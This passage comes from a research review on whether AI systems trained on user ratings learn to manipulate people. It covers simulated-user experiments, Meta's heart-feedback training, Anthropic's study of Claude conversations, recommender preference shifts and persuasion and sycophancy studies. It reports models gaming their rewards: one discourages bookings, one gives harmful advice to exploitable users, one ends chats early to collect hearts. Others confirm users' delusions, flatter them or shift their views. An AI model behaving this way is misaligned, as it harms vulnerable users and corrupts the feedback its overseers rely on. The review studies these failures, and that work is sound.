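The therapy failure is easier to fix than the booking one. A developer who sees the filter reject nearly every conversation knows something is wrong and can stop the training. There was no such warning in the booking case, because each discouraging remark looked harmless on its own. A stronger filter than GPT-4o-mini might have recognised the pattern, but training would also have selected for remarks that got past that filter.

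### Whether real users would teach the same lesson

The main objection to these experiments is that no real person rated anything. A language model told to play a gullible user may reward heroin advice far more readily than any human would. The settings also favoured manipulation, since the booking tool never worked and harmful actions led to better ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show what behaviour can emerge and did not try to estimate how often it does.

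Williams and colleagues mainly reply that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for a model to learn to steer them. Some real people reward validation, rate a conversation before its consequences appear, or fail to see what a chatbot has done on their behalf. The reply is persuasive that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show that real ratings give as clear a signal as simulated ones. Williams and colleagues also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues, but the critique of that experiment has weakened its support for their argument.

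El and Zou (2025) found smaller effects in a later study, *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred. Across two training methods and five kinds of bad content, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase. The largest increase was in false claims in one model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Under the same method, false claims in the other model's posts fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

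El and Zou also showed one model's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. The gains in simulated approval therefore carried over to real people to some extent. But misrepresentation in those pitches had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, so this check provides little evidence about whether people would reward serious deception.

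The closest test with real users comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on scores for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety at once. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

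| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the model learned to end conversations early, sometimes saying "bye" turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

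This is clear reward hacking with real users, but it is clumsy and fairly harmless. Han and colleagues did not report that the model lied or encouraged dangerous acts, although they did not test whether it treated vulnerable users differently. Some of the conditions for such behaviour were present, since their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals because users rarely reward them. The researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract this.

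Real feedback is also sparse, with users giving hearts to only about one reply in a thousand. If 2 per cent of users were exploitable and reacted as often as everyone else, a million replies would yield roughly 20 hearts from them, and a billion would yield 20,000. Williams and colleagues argue that the number of such examples matters more than their share, which would put the largest services at greatest risk. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that user ratings can affect a product's behaviour in more serious ways than extra goodbyes, though OpenAI did not isolate their effect. Nobody has yet shown that real users' ratings teach a model to single out vulnerable people.

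### A verdict, an action and a value judgement

Williams and colleagues chose not to call their models' behaviour "tampering", because the word suggests a deeper and more lasting change in people, such as in their values. Their simulated users had fixed standards, and in most settings the model learned to get a better *verdict* under those standards. In the risky-advice setting, it also learned to change a person's *action*. It did not have to change a *value judgement*, meaning what the person thinks is right or important in the case at hand.

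The experiments also left little time for deeper influence. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make long-range manipulation more effective. So far, their results concern influence that is rewarded almost immediately.

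*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the deeper kind in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 sycophancy study.

They illustrate their categories with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade her that the land is only scrub, which gives her a false belief. It might instead pressure her into ranking the economy above the forest when she cares more about the forest, which distorts her value judgement. Or her beliefs and value judgements might be accurate, but she submits a public comment, drafted by the AI, that doesn't express her position, so only her action is out of line with her values.

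### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Because a conversation seldom reveals what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". The larger model also checked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, including actions based on a false belief and expressions of regret.

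Combining the study's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary gives the following rates:

| What the conversation might distort | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

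These rates are approximate. The automated ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader who rated every moderate case as severe would meet it. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

Moderate or severe potential was much more common when people discussed their lives. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Reflection about values would resemble the personal conversations more than the technical ones.

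When Claude distorted beliefs, it usually endorsed what the user already suspected and rarely invented something new. In severe cases it confirmed users' stories of surveillance and persecution, or their belief that they were prophets, and the users built further claims on each confirmation. Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. When Claude distorted value judgments, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told people what they should do. When it distorted actions, it wrote complete messages to partners and relatives, and some users who sent them later complained that "it wasn't me".

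Users nearly always asked for this, wanting to know whether they were in the wrong or what to write next, and they seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude goes along with it. The booking model, by contrast, steered people away from something they had asked for. The study didn't compare versions of Claude trained with and without user ratings, so it can't show whether such ratings caused any of this behaviour.

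### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Training on these ratings without correction would probably reward the behaviour.

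Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. This is limited evidence that people notice the harm and report it, partly because regret was one of the main signs used to identify these cases, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. For false beliefs, acting on the belief was enough to count, with or without regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of them showed no sign of doubt.

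The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic says that sycophancy has meanwhile declined from one generation of its models to the next.

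The researchers also checked whether a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, favours such answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit them from Claude and used best-of-N sampling, which keeps the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N, with N up to 32. The share of distorting replies hardly changed as N rose. This preference model, which had been trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, did not favour distorting replies as users' raw ratings did, but it did not discourage them either. The grader that identified distorting replies was noisy.

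### Why the missing value judgements matter most

Finding no distorted value judgements in 1.5 million conversations is evidence that the problem is rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on what share of cases the method would catch. If it would catch every case, the true rate is below about 1 in 500,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If it would catch only one case in a hundred, the limit rises to about 1 in 5,000, and if it would catch one in a thousand, to about 1 in 500. Nobody knows what share it would catch, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

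The method examines each conversation separately and mostly relies on the user to complain. People who come to regret a judgement may never return to tell the chatbot. Others may not realise that anything has happened, which Sharma and colleagues compare to losing oneself in a relationship and noticing only years later. They say that their result is not evidence of absence. The study reports how users rated such cases, so the rated conversations must have included at least a few.

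People can check false beliefs and bad actions against something outside their own judgement. Someone who believes in a conspiracy can encounter contrary facts, and someone who sends a cruel message sees the reply. But a person whose values have changed may judge the change by the new values and approve of it. The more completely an influence succeeds, the less likely its target is to express regret, so a method that relies on expressed regret is least able to detect the worst corruption.

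In the chain of trust, each person also passes these judgements on to the next. H1 might learn that an AI misled her about a fact and correct the error before choosing H2. But if the AI had changed what she considers a good successor, she would choose H2 by that changed standard, and H2 would have even less reason to object. A low rate of distortion per conversation would do little to protect people who consult an AI thousands of times before handing over.

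Even a perfect detector would not settle the dispute about what counts as distortion. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so they treat handing moral judgements to an AI as risky. They also accept that deferring to someone else can be reasonable, and that high ratings may reflect a real wish to defer. Christiano and colleagues' proposal explicitly lets people hand over to a machine that seems wiser. Under the definition used here, a person who does so counts as corrupted if they drifted into it through flattery, but not if they understood and accepted the arrangement beforehand, and their conversations with the AI might look much the same in either case.

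Telling them apart would require knowing what people valued, and which influences they would have accepted, before the AI became involved. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow users across many conversations. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving analysis tool, but usage records alone can't show what someone valued before their first conversation.

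## Whether recommenders change what people want

In most of the training experiments described so far, evaluators kept the same standards, and models learned to score better under them. A system could also raise its score by changing the standards. The nearest existing case is the recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products a person sees online. Clicks measure how well the system did, and what it shows may change what the person clicks on later. Recommenders are also useful to study because several teams have surveyed people, changed their feeds at random and surveyed them again, which gives some record of what people thought beforehand.

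Discussions of recommenders often conflate three claims: that these systems have an incentive to change people's preferences, that simulated systems act on this incentive, and that deployed systems measurably shift preferences. A short calculation can show that the incentive exists, but only experiments on people can show that deployed systems shift their preferences.

### A two-period example

Suppose a video app shows a user one video this month and one next month. At first, the user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a wildlife documentary and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a video about a celebrity feud. Seeing a feud video gives the user a taste for them, which raises the chance of a click to 90 per cent for a feud video and lowers it to 20 per cent for a documentary. Seeing a documentary doesn't change either chance.

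If developers reward the system for each click separately, it compares a 50 per cent chance of a click with a 40 per cent chance and shows a documentary both times, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. If they reward it for the total over both months, it does better by showing two feuds, for an expected total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 clicks. It loses 0.1 clicks in the first month and gains 0.4 in the second. Developers often give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, but here changing the user still earns the system more reward as long as a click next month counts for more than a quarter of a click today.

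The last two columns below score both videos by a single set of tastes, either the user's original tastes or the user's tastes after seeing a feud.

| What the app shows | Clicks it receives | Value by starting tastes | Value by changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Two feuds | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

A system rewarded click by click can also change people, but only by accident. If the user had started with a 60 per cent chance of clicking on a feud, the system would have shown feuds from the beginning and changed the user's tastes just as much, although the later gain played no part in the choice. Evidence that a recommender shifts tastes is therefore not enough to show that it has learned to do so to get more clicks later.

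Developers have good reasons to reward recommenders for long-run engagement. YouTube explored doing so partly to discourage clickbait. This change removes the incentive to recommend content that disappoints people, but it can also introduce an incentive to change what they want.

### What long-horizon training did to simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether training would find such a strategy. They represented each user's preference and each item of content as a direction, like a compass bearing. The closer an item's direction was to the user's, the more the user valued it. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a selection of items, and the user was most likely to choose the ones they valued most.

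The users' preferences then shifted according to an economic model in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. Users weighed what they liked now against what they expected the recommender to offer in future. Similarly, somebody in a small town might come to like country music because the only local venue plays nothing else.

The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly than users with other tastes. A recommender can get more engagement from predictable users, so it could gain by shifting users toward those tastes. All the users started with similar tastes.

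The long-horizon system moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A system trained to maximise only the next step's engagement did the same to a lesser degree. When users received random recommendations, their tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The figures below are total engagement per user, scored by three different sets of tastes.

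| System | By the user's tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one. But the content users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by the standards they held at the start.

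The penalty in the last row comes from the paper's main proposal. Carroll and colleagues list some *safe shifts*, meaning changes in taste they are willing to trust, and treat a large departure from these as a warning, without trying to say which changes are bad. One safe standard is no change at all. Another is the change that would happen "naturally", ideally in a person who could see and take in all the content there is. Nobody can observe such a person, so they use the change under random recommendations instead. The penalised system's reward adds all three columns of the table, so it earns less for content that users enjoy only because the system has changed them.

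How well this works depends on the weights. In the two-period example, suppose developers score the system on clicks plus w times the value of what it shows, judged by the user's starting tastes. Two documentaries then score 1.0 + 1.0w and two feuds score 1.3 + 0.8w, so the system still gains by changing the user, and behaves exactly as before, unless w is above 1.5.

The penalty also reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

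In practice, developers can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a second model to infer them from past choices, and used it both to simulate users and to score recommenders. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it gave an unpenalised system trained on these simulated users a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A developer relying on the model would have known which system was safer but would have badly underestimated the harm done by the other.

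Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Their simulation shows that a system can learn through ordinary training to change people when this increases its reward, but it can't show how often changing people would increase reward in real life. The simulated "preferences" are also momentary likings, which are very different from a person's considered values.

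### Preferences about preferences

A random feed is an odd standard for judging whether a change in what someone wants is healthy. Someone who uses a music app to learn to enjoy jazz may acquire a taste that random songs would not have given them, and the penalty would count this against the app. The penalty would also treat a change as safe if random content causes it too, even if the person hated the result.

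Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that analysing what caused a change in someone's preferences cannot show whether the change is welcome. They say a system needs to know the person's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys something but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and so would welcome a recommender that changed this taste.

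People care how their tastes change as well as what they change to. Most are happy for their tastes to develop through learning and experience, but not for someone else to engineer them without permission. The earlier definition of corrupted deliberation depends on these preferences about how tastes change. It needs the condition that the person understands the influence, because someone might welcome a change in taste only after the system has misled them about where it leads.

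Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders should ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them disown it. But informed consent would require the system to predict how a recommendation will change someone, and the learned model's errors in the 2022 simulation suggest that such predictions could be seriously wrong.

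Ashton and Franklin also argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Changing that wish might take something like a chronic illness. Meta-preferences therefore give a system's designers a more stable target than clicks. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first, and so get the user's approval for everything that followed. They don't know how hard that would be. This is a serious concern for reflection that lasts years, because an AI adviser would have far longer to change someone's meta-preferences than a single recommendation does.

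### Whose preferences should judge the change

In the two-period example, the user's starting tastes favour two documentaries and the changed tastes favour two feuds. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues calls a situation like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no course of action is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. In the paper's opening case, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order some. The assistant has to follow either her earlier preferences or her later ones. As with the reluctant piano pupil, knowing exactly how she would rate every outcome under each set of preferences doesn't settle which to follow.

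Existing training methods contain an unstated choice about which of a person's preferences count when those preferences change over time. A recommender trained on long-run clicks scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment, as in the column of clicks received. RLHF for chatbots comes closer to favoring later preferences, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. Training a system at length on a fixed record of someone's earlier preferences favors those earlier preferences.

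Siding with a person's earlier self can lead an AI to change that person, even though it sounds cautious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he has never pursued it. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will talk him into writing poetry and keep him at it, however miserable he becomes, changing his preferences as a side effect of satisfying the old ones.

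Updating the record from time to time may not help either, because if an AI has kept someone's views from changing, the person will still hold them when asked again.

Another option is to judge by the preferences people would have developed without the AI, which resembles the "natural" standard of the 2022 paper. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives up on helping people become wiser than they would have been alone. The objection is important for the chain of trust, where AI help is supposed to take people further than they could go without it. If every departure from the unaided path is suspect, that intended benefit would count as damage.

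They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve. The comparison is reassuring for everyday assistance, but less so for an AI that helps people decide what is ultimately worth wanting, because people have no agreed standard for good reflection.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

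Several teams have tested the effect of feeds on real people, nearly always by measuring political attitudes:

- Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube and made its recommendations more one-sided for some viewers.
- Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, to show more or less partisan hostility. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes the experiment.
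- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users to stay on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.
- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter Facebook, X and Reddit feeds in five ways, most of them meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.
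- Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed of an Indian app resembling TikTok with randomly chosen posts.

In the table, *polarisation* means the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. *S.d.* means standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from each other.

| Experiment | People | Length | Effect on attitudes |
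|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 | One session, 23 minutes on average | Almost none on gun control or the minimum wage |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Just over 1,200 | 10 days | Polarisation moved by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on: views 0.12 s.d. more conservative. Switched off: no detectable change. Polarisation unchanged in both cases |
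| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarisation fell by 0.027 s.d. |
| Kalra | 231,814 in the main analysis, about 8,000 in the surveys | Nearly 11 months | None detected |

Liu and colleagues gave some viewers four video recommendations split evenly between two sides of an issue. Others got three that matched the slant of the video they had just watched and one that opposed it. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, about the drop that random choice among the options would produce. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the only reliable effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same study out of three.

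The experiment was sensitive enough to detect modest changes, and it found that the opening video, which the researchers assigned, affected moderates' opinions. It is therefore good evidence against the idea that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises the average viewer. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. Williams and colleagues' simulated model learned to harm such a group when it made up 2 per cent of users, and an average over thousands of viewers could easily hide harm to a group that small.

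Field experiments on real platforms last longer, but a null result from them can be misleading. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. They spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change, which seemed to show that the algorithm had no political effect.

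Gauthier and colleagues show why this doesn't follow. About three-quarters of their participants already used X's algorithmic feed, and switching it off made no difference to them, as at Meta. The other 1,206 used the chronological feed. When the researchers switched the algorithm on for some of these, their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 per cent, but party loyalty did not change.

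The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organisations. It also led people to follow new accounts, and the share following at least one conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. Those accounts would keep supplying posts even after people returned to the chronological feed. By the time researchers switch an algorithm off, it may already have influenced whom people listen to. An AI that helps people reflect could similarly influence which books, experts or other AI systems they consult, and taking it away later would not restore the sources they would have chosen without it.

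A weakness of the comparison is that people choose the chronological feed themselves, and those who do may differ from other users in ways that affect how they react. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

Kalra's experiment is the closest real-world counterpart to the random feed that Carroll and colleagues used as their standard of natural change. The app gave about 2 million users random posts and left 6 million others on the usual algorithm. Kalra analysed the active Hindi-speaking users among them, concentrating on abusive posts, many of which targeted India's Muslim minority. Users given random posts saw 27 per cent fewer abusive posts but shared only 20 per cent fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they saw. People who had previously seen very little abuse now saw more, but did not share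 more. In surveys, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and Kalra could rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more.

This suggests that people's tastes are stubborn, and Kalra concludes that existing preferences mostly drive what they do. Three features of the study limit that conclusion:

- The users had been on the personalised feed before the experiment began. If it had already shaped their tastes, switching it off might not have reversed the change.
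- People on the random feed spent 35 per cent less time on the app, and the most affected users moved to other apps, which have recommenders of their own.
- The model that Kalra uses to explain the results assumes that preferences are fixed, so it can't also serve as evidence that they are.

The drop in usage also shows that Carroll and colleagues' baseline, a random feed, is a poor stand-in for having no recommender, because people dislike it and go elsewhere.

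Stray and colleagues ran the longest test of feeds that researchers designed to change how people feel. After several months, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other had narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person by only about one percentile. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news, although one of the five feeds added news stories from reliable sources. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

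The polarisation result was one of ten outcomes the team had planned to test, and it was significant only at the 5 per cent level. Piccardi and colleagues found a larger effect in the same direction in a ten-day experiment. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from that experiment, which took place at the most heated stage of the 2024 election among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

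Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform adopted their methods. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and the people who write popular posts had no reason to adapt to an experiment. Both points are plausible, and they apply equally to harmful algorithms. A small experiment can't reproduce what happens when a platform's ranking changes what everybody writes.

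### Which claim the evidence reaches

A system has an incentive to change what people want when it earns rewards over a long period, people's tastes can change, and some tastes are more profitable than others. This follows from those conditions, so the null results and small measured effects don't count against it. The 2022 simulation shows that training can find a profitable change in tastes without anyone intending it, at least in a simulated world built to contain one.

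For deployed systems, the experiments support only the narrower claim that what a feed shows can move some political opinions by a small amount. X's own algorithm did so within seven weeks. None of the experiments shows that a recommender changed people because that made them easier to satisfy. X's algorithm also raised engagement, but it may simply have promoted posts that attract attention, with the change in opinion as a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues add that the effects depend on what the platform's owner prefers, which is a different kind of influence from either of these.

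The experiments also did not measure what the theory is about. An opinion on a criminal investigation is partly a belief about facts, and feelings towards a political party are neither a taste in content nor a considered value. None of the teams asked people beforehand what they would like to want, so they could not have classified even a clear shift as welcome or unwelcome, using Ashton and Franklin's distinction. Moreover, feeds only select among things that other people have made, whereas a chatbot can argue with one person at length.

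A direct test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that differ only in the time horizon of their training objective. It would first record people's tastes, the tastes they hoped to acquire, and the kinds of influence they would accept. If the recommender with the longer horizon moved people further towards profitable tastes they had not wanted, the test would show that the incentive to change tastes has a real effect. Platforms have the users and the software to run such a test. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but they can't retrain the system that produces it.

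## Whether the influence lasts and builds up

The reflection in the chain of trust would take years, while most experiments on AI influence end within an hour. How much their results matter for that reflection depends on whether shifts in opinion fade or add up. Several teams have followed up with participants weeks or months after a conversation with an AI, and one team ran a chatbot that argued covertly with people for eight weeks.

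### How quickly one conversation fades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

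AI models moved opinions about 13 points more than the non-political chat did. Elite debaters moved them 8.3 points, although all 56 had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had picked the issues themselves. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points and ordinary crowdworkers 4.7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

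This adds to the same group's 2025 finding that more persuasive methods made models less accurate. Instructions alone, without any training for persuasion, caused part of that loss. When the researchers told one OpenAI model to give many facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent, according to a Bloomberg column that Investor.bg carried in Bulgarian. If listeners can't screen out false claims, any correction would have to happen over time.

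In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Effects on behaviour faded too. In another experiment by the same team, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the team offered them a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

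Shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained:

- In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on British political opinions after one month.
- In experiments before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris. About a third of the effect remained a month later, as one of the senior researchers told AFP in *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025).
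- Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot reduced polarisation over the Ukraine war by 20 percentage points and that the effect persisted for a month.

Together these results suggest that the fading slows down. If an effect kept 40 per cent of its size every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would remain after ten months, but the longest follow-up found about a seventh. The studies used different models and issues, so their figures don't form a single curve, but they fit a pattern in which most of a shift disappears quickly and a small part hardly fades. The lasting part is what matters for reflection over years, and its size is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 3 to 26 per cent of the original shift.

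Other people's arguments can remove an effect faster than time does. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the rise in belief, but the researchers knew who needed correcting and what the correct answer was.

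### Eight weeks of covert argument

A single conversation can show how influence fades, but not whether repeated influence builds up. The best evidence on repetition comes from a field experiment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally,
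- an ordinary chatbot,
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

With about 1,050 people in each group, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow this margin. The covert chatbot may therefore have had no effect, or an effect several times larger than the estimate, but it is unlikely to have had one as large as the open conversation did.

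The comparison probably favors the open conversation, because it came at the end and its effect had little time to fade. If that effect faded as much as those in the ten-month follow-up, about 3 of the 21 points would remain.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This follows a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had drawn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* between *receiving* a message and *accepting* it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they mostly measure acceptance.

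The average covert shift was about 9 per cent of the open one, and this small effect could therefore reflect either rare exposure or weak persuasion. If covert argument moved people as much as open argument did whenever they encountered it, fewer than one participant in ten would have needed to encounter it to produce that average. If all participants encountered it many times, its effect was extremely weak.

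Persuaders outside the laboratory also struggle to get people to listen. CBS News reports in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that the firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 American midterm campaign, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments hasn't carried over to the real world. Covert influence would be hard to spot, so the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than the field experiment.

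People who reflect with AI help have already passed the receiving step, because they choose to ask the AI about the questions they are trying to settle. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheet formulas might discuss an economic policy with it twice in eight weeks, while a person using it to work out what to value might discuss little else. The result is therefore more reassuring about ordinary users than about people who reflect with an AI every day.

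In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side persuaded people, while models that simply discussed the issue had no detectable effect. The confidence interval for the latter ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This suggests that a model's political slant doesn't persuade people much unless something also leads the model to argue for it. In these experiments, that was an instruction, but training on approval could in principle do the same.

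### Flattery and the return visit

Influence could also build up if people keep going back to an AI that flatters them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such flattery in advice about quarrels in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

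They then ran two experiments on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either sided with them or agreed with the majority. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the sycophantic version than after the other one.

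| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |

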